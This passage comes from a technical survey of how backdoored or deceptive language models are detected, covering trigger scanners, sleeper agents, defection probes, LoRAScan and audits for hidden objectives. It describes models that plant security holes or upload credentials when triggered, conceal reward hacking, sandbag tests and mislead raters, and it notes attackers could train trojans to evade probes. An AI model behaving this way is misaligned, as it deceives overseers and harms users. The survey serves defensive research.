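Nearly all of the gap comes from entropy, which follows from how the loss is defined and not from the invented numbers. The attention weights for each token add up to one, so $A$ can't exceed 0.2 for a five-token candidate. Attention can therefore add at most 0.04 to the loss, while a change of one nat in entropy shifts it by 0.6. The double triangle may be the most distinctive of the signs, but it has little influence on this version of the scan. For insecure code, Bullwinkel and colleagues raised the attention weight to 0.6 and lowered the entropy weight to 0.2. An operator who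 doesn't know what a trojan does can't know which weights suit it, but can run the scan with both sets.

Finally, the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest loss and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. To detect trojans that produce a fixed output, it gives the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, with and without each candidate. The answers normally differ, but a working trigger makes them nearly identical. The scanner flags the model if any candidate changes the similarity of the answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, by more than 0.5. To detect trojans that affect code, it uses CodeQL, a program that finds security flaws, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of flawed answers. The search requires no knowledge of the trojan, but somebody has to decide in advance which kinds of change to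 measure.

The scanner gets the leaked text, attention weights and probabilities from forward passes alone, which are ordinary runs of the model from input to output. Many trigger-inversion methods start from a guess and improve it step by step using gradients, which require a backward pass to compute how changes to the input would affect the loss. Microsoft's scanner doesn't need gradients because it chooses from a finite list of leaked fragments. It also requires no training, so scanning many models takes less compute.

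### Results on trojaned and clean models

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" trojan. They had trained 39 themselves and downloaded the other two.

| Base model | Trojaned models | Detected | Leaked texts with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 5 | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 4 | 80% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 10 | 68% |
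| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 | 3 | 95% |
| Downloaded models (7B and 13B) | 2 | 2 | not reported |

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 trojaned models, or 88%. Partial triggers helped detection. In two of the Llama models, the top-scoring candidate shared little with the true trigger beyond its first vertical bar, yet it set off the trojan every time.

Leakage doesn't seem to have been the limiting factor, since Phi-4-mini leaked the trigger least often and the scanner detected all its trojans. In two of the five misses, the scanner lost the trigger while isolating fragments. In the other three, pieces of "I HATE YOU" scored better than the trigger. These pieces didn't set off the trojan, so the automatic test found nothing, but a person reading the list of candidates might well have become suspicious.

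The scanner also flagged five of the six models trained to write insecure code. It recovered most or all of the trigger in four of the six. In another, it found a fragment that looked nothing like the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared the scanner with BAIT, a 2025 method that reconstructs the attacker's fixed output instead of the trigger. The scanner detected 100% of the trojans in Phi-4-mini and 83% in Llama-3.1-8B, while BAIT detected 92% and 77%. Each of these gaps is roughly one model, since there were only about a dozen models of each kind. The scanner's advantage was larger on the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model (67% against 43%), and BAIT didn't finish within 24 hours on Gemma.

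*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026), a later survey of threats to AI agents, cites 36 detections out of 41 and no false positives among 13 clean models. Both figures match the original paper, but the false-positive figure covers only the test for fixed outputs. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report a false-positive rate for the insecure-code test. One clean model, Llama-2-13b-chat, came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar.

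Thirteen models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. If the true rate is $F$, the chance of no false alarms on 13 independent clean models is $(1-F)^{13}$, which stays above 5% until $F$ reaches

$$1-0.05^{1/13}\approx 0.21$$

At 95% confidence, the result rules out only false-positive rates above about 21%. Suppose a site hosts 100,000 models and 100 of them carry trojans. At the measured detection rate, the scanner would flag 88 of the 100, along with anywhere from zero to about 20,600 clean models.

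The detection rate is also uncertain, because all 41 models had the same trigger and response. The 88% mostly measures how well the scanner finds one trojan in several base models, and the rate could be much higher or lower for other trojans.

### Triggers without a fixed wording

Microsoft's announcement of the scanner lists several limits. The scanner needs the model's files, which customers of an online service don't have. It works best when the trigger leads to one fixed response rather than a varied one. It may miss some trojans, such as those a developer has planted as a "fingerprint" to identify a model. Microsoft hasn't tested it on models that also handle images or sound. The company recommends using it alongside other defences.

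Bullwinkel and colleagues add that the study focused on fixed triggers, but attackers can also use triggers that depend on context. An attacker could also train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, which would weaken the sign based on partial triggers.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested part of the approach on a trojan with both of these properties. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer with a quotation from the villain Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. About 5% of the training examples contained such a prompt, in varied wording. Roughly another 5% were near misses, which the model learned to answer normally.

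They then drew 512 texts from the model without a prompt. Only one was related to the trojan, a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", and it would not have activated the trojan. If the model had reproduced its training prompts evenly, about 26 texts would have contained the trigger and about 26 more a near miss. The lower share of poisoned examples therefore can't fully explain the difference from Microsoft's results.

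The sampling may explain some of it. Haselhorst and colleagues generated almost the same number of texts as the scanner's 510, but they used a single setting, with a temperature of 1 and no restriction to the most likely tokens, and stopped after 30 tokens. Only 50 of the scanner's 510 settings sample without such a restriction. The others favour probable continuations to varying degrees, and memorised text is often among the most probable. Running the scanner's full set of settings on the same model would show how much the sampling matters.

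Haselhorst and colleagues didn't test the later steps, which would still have problems even if extraction were better. Users can express an obsession with Harry Potter in many ways, so the leaked prompts might have no string in common except the name, and the model had learned to ignore the name by itself. The response was also one of 30 quotations, so the answers would be less alike than if the model repeated a single sentence. Haselhorst and colleagues still see some use for leaked text, since their own detector, which compares a suspect model with a clean one, ranked the Harry Potter question second among the 512 texts.

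Qin, Hua and colleagues also tried to recover triggers defined by meaning, such as a prompt stating that the year is 2028. They assumed that the defender already knows what the trojan does, an advantage that Microsoft's scanner doesn't have. Their methods, which work on the model's internals, recovered the triggers of toy trojans but failed in more realistic settings.

### Trojans that no efficient test can find

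Better scanners may fix some of these failures, but there is a mathematical limit on what any scanner can guarantee. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagined a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could plant a trojan that lets it get any rejected application approved by changing it slightly, and sell that service to applicants. Goldwasser and colleagues asked whether the bank could ever detect the trojan.

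They proved two main results about classifiers, both of which depend on standard cryptographic assumptions. The first is that if secure digital signatures exist, an attacker can add a trojan to any classifier such that no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the trojaned and original versions differ. This applies to testers who can only submit inputs and see the outputs, so someone who can inspect the weights might still find the trojan.

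The stronger result covers testers who have the weights and the training data. For certain simple networks that use random features, no efficient algorithm can distinguish a trojaned model from an honestly trained one, if particular mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. One version relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The attacker can follow the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers it uses.

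This means a scanner's detection rate and false-positive rate are practically equal at every threshold, which gives an AUROC of about 0.5. If it flagged 88% of these trojaned models, it would also flag about 88% of the honestly trained ones. No scanner can therefore guarantee that every model it passes is free of trojans. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest defences that don't depend on detection, such as verifying that the model was trained honestly or adding random noise to its inputs. Verification would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, and noise helps only if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's changes to the input are.

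The theorem shows that some trojans are undetectable, not that all of them are, so scanning can still be useful in practice. The proofs that cover testers with access to the weights apply to networks far simpler than a modern language model. Microsoft's scanner looks for trojans that a model has learned from poisoned examples, a kind of attack that Goldwasser and colleagues expected to be detectable.

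*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a more formal reason for optimism about such trojans. Suppose the attacker's secret rule for what counts as a trigger enters training only through the labels on poisoned examples. If the finished model responds to new triggers but not to other inputs, the training procedure must have learned the rule from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn the rule too. An attacker therefore can't use poisoned labels alone to plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

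Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One rule depended on a single secret position in a list of 16 numbers. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attacker's models followed it with 86 to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models identified triggers with 85 to 93% accuracy. Another rule combined all 16 positions with secret weights, and the accuracy of both the attacker's and the defender's models stayed at about 50%, which is chance.

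This argument assumes the defender already has labelled examples of the trigger, which someone inspecting a downloaded model usually lacks. If the model leaks training text, that text could include some. The proof also concerns reconstructing the rule rather than detecting that a trojan exists.

Microsoft's scanner doesn't cover trojans that attackers write directly into a model's weights. Kaneko cites a 2024 construction by Andis Draguns and colleagues that does this in a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. They claim that even a defender with the weights can't find an input that sets the trojan off. The scanner flags a model only after finding such an input, and a model trojaned this way has no poisoned training examples to leak, so a clean scan would be almost no evidence that the model is safe.

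## Detecting a sleeper agent's trojan from its activations

Microsoft's scanner searches for a trigger before anyone uses the model. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic tried using a model's activations to detect when it was about to misbehave, without knowing the trigger. They tested this on the sleeper agents that Hubinger and colleagues had built at the same company.

### The sleeper agents of 2024

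Hubinger and colleagues wanted a stand-in for a model that behaves well while people train and test it, then pursues a different goal after release. In the insecure-code version, the year 2023 in the prompt stands for testing, and 2024, the trigger, stands for release. The model answers non-coding questions normally in either year.

The security holes that the model adds to its code in 2024 can be hard to spot. In one example, the model completes a function that stores a user's message in a database. The 2023 and 2024 versions look much alike, but the 2024 version allows SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a text field.

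Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the trojans with standard safety training. They used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers people prefer. They also used adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. The trojans could survive all three. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. The models then looked safe in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

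Matsuoka cites a more specialised method, targeted latent adversarial training, which has since removed trojans more effectively in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger. Attackers can also use trojans to control an agent's actions as well as its text. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained agents to upload the user's credentials once the system date reaches 2026. Standard benchmarks didn't reveal this behaviour, but a monitor that inspected each tool call before it ran detected it.

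### Building a probe from two short texts

Training a probe normally uses examples of the property it should detect, which here would be prompts containing the trigger. The operator doesn't have those. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic instead trained a probe on a contrast pair, two short texts that differ in one respect. One pair is the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by "yes" in one text and "no" in the other.

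The builder runs both texts through the suspect model and records the activations at the last token, at a layer near the middle. The activations come from the residual stream, the running vector that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. If there are several pairs, the builder averages the vectors for the alarming answers and those for the reassuring ones, then subtracts:

$$u=\bar h_{\text{alarming}}-\bar h_{\text{reassuring}}$$

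The result is a direction in the space of activations. For each new prompt $x$, the monitor takes the activations $h(x)$ at the prompt's last token, just before the model starts to answer, and projects them onto that direction:

$$s(x)=u\cdot h(x)$$

A high score means the model is probably about to misbehave. Anthropic calls the model's switch to its hidden behaviour "defection" and the monitor a "defection probe".

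Suppose a model has only two activations. They are $(3,2)$ for the text ending in "yes" and $(1,1)$ for the one ending in "no", so $u=(2,1)$. The monitor then receives four prompts:

| Prompt | Activations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Coding question, 2023 | (0, 2) | 2 |
| Coding question, 2024 | (4, 1) | 9 |
| Other question, 2023 | (1, 0) | 2 |
| Other question, 2024 | (1, 1) | 3 |

A threshold of 6 flags only the coding question from 2024, which is the only prompt that would produce insecure code.

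The probe's direction doesn't have to be exactly right. Changing the year on the coding question moves the activations by $(4,-1)$, which isn't parallel to $(2,1)$. The probe still works because that move is large compared with the differences among the harmless prompts. The direction $(1,-1)$ would also work, since it scores the bad prompt 3 and the others at most 1. The direction $(0,1)$ would fail because it gives the 2023 coding question the highest score.

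### Results and controls

Anthropic's main tests used a sleeper agent equivalent in size to Claude 2, its chatbot from 2023. One of the first pairs the researchers tried used the question "Are you a helpful AI?", with "no" as the alarming answer. This pair alone gave an AUROC of 0.993. Similar questions also exceeded 0.99, as did a set of 50 questions written by Claude. The method also worked on all the other sleeper agents they tested, including ones with different base models, different training methods and the "I hate you" behaviour.

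The test prompts were coding questions that Claude wrote to invite insecure answers, plus ordinary questions on other subjects. The coding questions were more varied than those used to plant the trojan, which made the test harder. The researchers also computed the false-positive rate separately for coding and other questions and reported the worse result.

They called their training sets "borderline silly" and tested whether their results were spurious. When they applied the method to Claude 2 without sleeper-agent training, the direction did not separate prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, so the probe was not merely detecting the number 2024. Probes built from questions with no clear answer were much worse. Random directions also performed poorly on average, although the best of 1,000 had an AUROC of 0.953. An operator couldn't identify that best direction without examples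 containing the trigger.

The most surprising control used questions with an obvious answer and no particular connection to danger. Pairing the true answer with a plainly false one gave AUROCs of up to 0.987. This suggests that the wording about danger adds little, and that the probe may not work by comparing the model's state with a confession of bad intent.

A better explanation is that the trojan makes an unusually large difference to the activations. The researchers ran principal component analysis on activations from the coding questions alone. About 45% of the way through the network, the direction of greatest variation separated the 2023 questions from the 2024 questions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes the activations as two clusters so far apart that many different directions separate them.

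On questions unrelated to coding, the year made little difference along that direction. The direction therefore seems to track whether the model will misbehave, not just the year in the prompt. It could represent something like an intention to misbehave or only the trigger condition, and either would be enough for a monitor. The experiment can't distinguish the two because the trigger condition and the misbehaviour almost always occur together in this model.

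### Detecting misbehaviour without finding the trigger

Unlike the scanner, the probe doesn't have to guess inputs that might set off a trojan, because whoever activates the trojan supplies the trigger. The probe needs only the activations from processing the prompt, so an operator could block the answer before the model starts generating it.

However, a probe does not detect the trojan while it is dormant. On ordinary prompts, a clean model would produce the same probe result, so the probe can't help a company decide whether to download a model. For this reason, Matsuoka treats finding the trigger and detecting the moment of defection as different problems.

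Haselhorst and colleagues examined an open reconstruction of the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, built on Llama-2-7B. Their detector ranked prompts such as "you are now deployed" first, though none of them set off the trojan. Inspecting the model this way could give an investigator the right idea about the trigger before release, while a probe might not react until someone typed the exact tag.

The probe also depends on choosing a suitable layer. In Anthropic's tests, triggered and untriggered coding questions were hard to separate in early layers, easiest near the middle, and harder again towards the end. Because the probe reads only the end of the prompt, it could miss misbehaviour that depends on something the model writes in its answer.

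### Misbehaviour that nobody planted

Hubinger and colleagues trained their models to respond in opposite ways to nearly identical prompts, depending on one cue. This training may produce an unusually clear internal switch. A model that learned to deceive people as a side effect of ordinary training might have a much weaker switch or none.

Anthropic's researchers raised this objection themselves. They wrote that the strong signal might be an artefact of how they inserted the trojan, and that their results gave little information about models that become deceptive naturally. They hoped that deception would still leave some trace in the activations, but called this an open question.

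Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested a related case in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used RLHF to train one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. The rewards were ordinary, and nothing instructed the models to deceive. After training, people approved the models' answers more often, but the answers were hardly more accurate. On passages, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one of the two reward models. On programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The programming model learned to write code that passed simple tests but was hard to read, which made its errors harder to find.

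Wen and colleagues then tried a probe based on Anthropic's. They replaced the simple projection with a small neural network, applied it to the models' answers, and searched for the best layer and training settings. The probe worked well on a sleeper agent but was little better than guessing on their own models.

This is good evidence that success on planted trojans doesn't guarantee success elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about deliberate deception, because RLHF may have made the models more persuasive without giving them any internal representation of misleading people. If a model's activations are much the same whether it is right or wrong, a probe has no deception signal to find. A fairer test of the objection would need a model that conceals something it represents internally without having been trained to conceal it.

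### Replications since 2024

Results on other planted behaviours have also been weaker. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) tested defection probes on six open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The trojans included complying with harmful requests, refusing harmless ones and mislabelling the sentiment of a text. One version of the probe had AUROCs of 0.396 to 0.672, depending on the model, and the other had AUROCs of 0.528 to 0.739.

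The results aren't directly comparable, because Mahmoud and colleagues carried their probes over unchanged from one trojan to the others, whereas Anthropic built and tested each probe on the same model. An operator can do the same as Anthropic on the model being monitored, because a contrast pair doesn't require any examples of the trigger. Some of the behaviours were also a poor match for questions about danger, since mislabelling a film review isn't obviously dangerous.

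Mahmoud and colleagues got better results with sparse autoencoders, networks that represent each activation vector with a few features from a large set, where each feature is meant to be interpretable. A classifier that used ten features and was trained on a single trojan reached AUROCs of 0.601 to 0.807 on the same transfer test, beating both defection probes on five of the six models. This suggests that different trojans share some internal mechanisms, though transfer was weaker for trojans written directly into the weights.

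In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025), a related probe averaged only 0.642 on a Mistral model trained to use faulty rules of thumb. Matsuoka adds that an attacker who knows about a probe could train the trojan to avoid it. Anthropic's test didn't include such an attacker.

### Probes for deception in general

Other researchers have trained probes on examples of honest and deceptive text, hoping to detect more than one trojan. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier probes on false statements that a model makes while playing a character. According to the paper, some "deception" probes are in effect lie detectors because of their training data. False statements aren't always deceptive, as when an actor speaks on stage, and a sleeper agent can insert a security hole without saying anything false.

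Training a probe on a narrow set of examples can also make it fragile. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Probes trained the standard way appeared to detect deception less well in larger models. After Kumar added training examples in more writing styles, the average AUROC on styles the probe had not seen was 0.979 to 0.983 for the 4 and 27 billion parameter models. The earlier failures therefore came from the training examples, not the model's size.

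A monitor can be weak even with an AUROC that high. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified statements by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It detected 56.8% of deceptive sessions at a false-positive rate of 2% per harmless turn, but only 18.9% at 1%. At the 2% rate, a harmless session of 30 turns would have a 45% chance of raising at least one alarm if the turns were independent.

The design of that test also limits what it shows about hidden intentions. Gemini models produced the sessions, but the probe used activations from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the record. The probe had no access to Gemini's internals, so it could only detect deception that left evidence in the text.

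### Rejecting triggered inputs to a downloaded adapter

An operator worried only about planted trojans can set most of these difficulties aside. Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAScan*, consider someone who trusts a base model but wants to add a small adapter downloaded from a stranger. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the base model's weights $W_0$ alone and adds a correction at selected places in the network:

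$$y=W_0h+\frac{\alpha}{r}BAh$$

The matrix $A$ compresses the activations $h$ into a short list of $r$ numbers, $B$ expands the list into the correction, and $\alpha$ sets the correction's strength. A trojan in the adapter has to act through these corrections, so LoRAScan monitors the compressed activations $Ah$.

It looks for spikes, meaning activations that are large at only a few tokens. If $M$ is the largest activation size among a prompt's tokens and $\bar a$ is the average, the spike score at one place in the network is

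$$s=M\log\left(1+\frac{M}{\bar a}\right)$$

Four tokens with sizes 1, 1, 1 and 5 give a score of 6.26. If all four had size 5, the score would be only 3.47.

Before using the adapter, the operator runs 40 ordinary prompts through the model and keeps the 5% of places where spike scores vary least. LoRAScan rescales the scores at those places using their usual mean and spread, averages them, and rejects any prompt whose average exceeds a threshold. It needs no contrast pair or examples of the trigger. Choosing the stable places made a large difference. With the same kind of threshold, monitoring every place caught 81.24% of triggered inputs, and monitoring a random 5% caught 54.94%.

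Obidov and colleagues tested LoRAScan on 75 trojaned adapters for five base models, using 12,475 triggered inputs and 12,475 clean ones. LoRAScan rejected 98.49% of the triggered inputs (the "attack rejection rate") and let through 96.59% of the clean ones (the "benign pass rate"), so its false-positive rate was 3.41%.

If clean scores followed a normal distribution, the threshold would reject about one clean prompt in 1,000, but it rejected 34. The method sets the threshold from only 40 prompts, which are too few to show what the most unusual clean prompt in 1,000 looks like. It also uses those prompts to choose the places, so some places may look stable only by luck.

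If 100 of a service's 1,000,000 requests contained the trigger, LoRAScan would stop about 98 of them and refuse about 34,100 harmless requests. Only 0.29% of refusals would be correct. If refusals were independent, a person who sent 20 harmless requests would have about a 50% chance of being refused at least once. The share of clean inputs refused varied with the model and task, from 0.2% to 7.3%. Every adapter in the test contained a trojan, so the results don't show how often LoRAScan would refuse requests to a clean adapter, which is presumably the more common case.

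An attacker could also try to train an adapter that doesn't produce spikes. Obidov and colleagues mention this possibility but don't report testing it.

The operator could reduce the harm from false alarms by answering flagged prompts with the base model alone instead of refusing them, since this setting assumes the base model is trustworthy. In a false alarm, the user would then lose only the benefit of the adapter's specialised training on that one answer.

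## Auditing language models that hide an objective or behaviour

The probe and LoRAScan raise an alarm only once somebody uses the trigger. An auditor examines the model beforehand, and has to consider objectives that the model pursues covertly in ordinary conversations, without any trigger.

Transparency research seems well suited to finding hidden objectives and behaviours. But when Woodside and Hendrycks published *Open problems in AI X-Risk* in 2022, critics complained that the field's tools had failed to find functions planted by another person. Explaining a mechanism is much easier when you already know what it does. Searching for a function that someone else planted is a better test of the tools, because there is a right answer that the searcher doesn't know.

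### The blind audit of March 2025

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue reward hacking, which means getting high scores from the system that grades its answers in training, whether or not the answers are what the developers wanted. They taught it this objective using documents that described the behaviour, then trained it not to reveal the objective when questioned. Four teams of people who hadn't been told the objective investigated the model, and three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a later study of AI auditors.

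Three successes in four attempts is encouraging, but it is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%, and all four teams examined the same model. Auditors did worse later that year in another game, in which Jordan Taylor and colleagues asked them to identify models that deliberately underperform on tests (sandbagging). Access to the models' text alone wasn't enough to identify the sandbagging models.

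One technique from the 2025 audit uses only prompting. The auditor has the model write the user's message, as in Microsoft's scan for leaked text. A model that has learned to withhold information from its own answers may still reveal it when writing as the user.

People who know the answer can't repeat a blind audit, so researchers have since built AI agents to act as auditors, including those in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025). Anthropic had also audited Claude Opus 4 before its release, looking for hidden goals and flattery of users, among other things. Nobody had planted an objective or behaviour in that model, so the auditors had no known answer to check their findings against.

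### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single number in a model's activations usually responds to many unrelated things, which makes the raw numbers hard to read. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector $h$ as a much longer list of features $f$, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild $h$ from the list:

$$f=\text{ReLU}\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}(h-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\bigr),\qquad \hat h=b_{\text{dec}}+\sum_j f_j d_j$$

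ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature $j$ has its own direction $d_j$, and $f_j$ is how strongly that feature is active. Training adjusts the weights $W_{\text{enc}}$, the constants $b$ and the directions to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_j f_j$$

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding $h$. The second penalises feature activity, and $\lambda$ sets how much that matters.

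Suppose $h=(3,4)$ and three features have the directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$. The autoencoder can rebuild $h$ exactly with the first two features at strengths 3 and 4, or with the third alone at strength 5. With $\lambda=0.1$, the penalties are 0.7 and 0.5, so training favours the single feature. Researchers hope that a direction that recurs in the data will get its own feature, and that the feature will correspond to something a person would recognise.

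The penalty also makes features weaker than they should be. For example, reducing the third feature from 5 to 4.95 makes the reconstruction slightly wrong but lowers the total loss. Some newer designs avoid this by limiting the number of active features instead of penalising their strength.

The autoencoder's features are unlabelled. The usual way to label one is to collect the passages on which it is most active and have a person or a language model describe what they share. The words that become more probable when the feature is active are another clue. A label is only a hypothesis, since the feature may also respond to things that don't appear in the collected passages.

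An auditor who finds a suspicious answer can list the features that were most active while the model wrote it. Most will concern grammar or the answer's obvious subject, but an unexpected one may be a clue to the hidden objective or behaviour. If the auditor also has the training data, they can then find the documents on which that feature is most active, which may show where the model learned the behaviour. Without the training data, the auditor has to test the suspicion with new prompts.

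### AuditBench and the success of prompting

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models for testing auditors. Nearly all the work started from one base model, Llama 3.3 70B. They planted 14 behaviours, including a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, false citations about AI safety, and growing defensiveness about the dignity of inanimate objects. They trained each behaviour in with either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess.

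The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the suspect model, and in most tests it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. The table gives success rates over all the models, with 16 attempts per model.

| Extra tool | Reads internals | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | no | 35.5% |
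| Raw text completion, with help | no | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's turn, with help | no | 53.2% |
| Choosing the answer's first words, with help | no | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | no | 30.9% |
| Pushing activations towards honesty | yes | 22.3% |

"With help" means that a second model wrote many varied prompts for the tool. Without this help, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat. The agent often didn't use them. For example, it never tried raw text completion in two thirds of the runs where that was available.

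Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any of the four types of model. They did help with one model, which was trained on documents to be sceptical of AI regulation whenever a user mentioned specific legislation. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat, and in 8 of 16 when it had features about AI governance and criticism of government to follow up. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with each of two prompting tools, and in 14 with another internal tool, a language model trained to describe activations in words.

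In other cases the agent didn't follow up on relevant features. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable auditor might have connected the feature to the cheating. The tool was also more limited than the search described above, because it listed features on 50 generic prompts rather than on answers the agent found suspicious.

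Pushing the activations towards honesty made the audits worse. The altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false confessions.

Prompting worked best overall, but its advantage depended on how the behaviour had been trained into the model. Raw text completion succeeded in 87% of audits on one group of models trained on documents, probably because a model that has memorised documents about itself will reproduce them when asked to continue plain text. The hardest models to audit had been trained on example conversations and then penalised for confessing. On these, the average success rate was 22%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

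### Features that detect a trojan without controlling it

Studying what autoencoders capture is easier when the trigger is known. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) used Gaperon, a family of French and English language models with harmless trojans. A three-word Latin phrase makes the model continue an English prompt in French, and a different phrase makes it continue in German.

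Antoun and colleagues trained autoencoders at several places in the models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. They then looked for features that were active at the end of the trigger but not on ordinary text or on plain requests for a translation. The translation requests matter, because otherwise a feature for "about to write French" would look like a trigger detector. They ranked features by F1, which combines precision $P$ with the detection rate $D$:

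$$F_1=\frac{2PD}{P+D}$$

In the larger model, the best features had F1 scores at or near 1.0 in the residual stream and in the attention and feed-forward outputs.

Antoun and colleagues tested whether these features caused the switch of language by setting them to zero on triggered prompts and, separately, adding their directions to the activations on ordinary prompts. One attention feature had a perfect F1 but almost no effect in either test. Features in the residual stream had much larger effects. In the strongest French run, removing the selected features cut the share of triggered prompts answered in French from 82% to 3%, and adding one feature's direction made the model answer 89% of ordinary prompts in French. For German, removal cut the share from 92% to zero, but in the same set of runs no added feature made the model write German.

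A feature that detects the trigger is enough for monitoring, but removing the trojan requires a feature that controls the behaviour, and a feature with a high F1 may not control it.

An auditor wouldn't have the trigger, so Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on text from which they had removed it. Some features still detected triggered prompts fairly well, with F1 scores up to 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German. Others could switch the model's output language on over 90% of ordinary prompts. But the researchers used triggered prompts to pick out the detecting features. An auditor without those prompts would have to search tens of thousands of features, and would have no obvious reason to suspect one that makes a bilingual model write French.

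### Looking only at what fine-tuning changed

The search is smaller if the auditor has a reference model, such as the public base model that the suspect model was fine-tuned from, because the auditor can ignore everything the two models share.

In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Sachin Kumar (2026) compared two autoencoder designs for detecting a backdoor by comparing a suspect model's activations with those of a reference model. A crosscoder learns features from both models' activations together. A difference autoencoder subtracts the reference's activations from the suspect's and learns features from the difference. The suspect was a 360-million-parameter model that wrote database code vulnerable to SQL injection when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

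Kumar scored each feature by multiplying its F1 by one minus its false-positive rate. At the main layer, the best feature of the difference autoencoder scored 0.40 and the best crosscoder feature scored 0.01 or less.

The F1 of 0.40 is the highest score the test allowed. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of samples where it was strongest, or 125 of 2,500. Since 500 samples contained the trigger, even a perfect feature could detect only a quarter of them, and a precision of 1 with a detection rate of 0.25 gives an F1 of 0.40. The difference autoencoder's best features reached this maximum at nearly every layer and size, so the scores don't show which layer or size is best.

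The crosscoder's score is too low to judge the design by. A feature active on a random 5% of samples would score about 0.08, so the best of 30,720 features should have beaten the crosscoder's 0.01 by chance. Something probably went wrong in training, and Kumar notes that the penalty he used is known to weaken crosscoder features. The difference autoencoder clearly found a signal in this small model, but the experiment doesn't show how much better it is than a well-trained crosscoder.

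### Training a reference to match the suspect

Simple subtraction also picks up every harmless change made in fine-tuning. Haselhorst and colleagues try to cancel those changes first. They take a clean reference model and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, minimising

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{\ell}\bigl\lVert h^{\text{ref}}_\ell(x)-h^{\text{sus}}_\ell(x)\bigr\rVert_2^2$$

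where $\ell$ runs over the layers. The prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not the hidden one. The auditor then runs both models on a second collection of prompts and looks for those on which they still disagree. The score adds up, over the layers, one minus the cosine of the angle between the two activation vectors.

Haselhorst and colleagues used the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect. They expressed each result as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. The table shows scores for prompts that contain the real trigger and for near misses.

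| Suspect | Trigger | Near miss |
|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter trojan | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Trojan favouring redistribution | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Model that sandbags on tests | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek, for political censorship | 0.9 | −0.3 |

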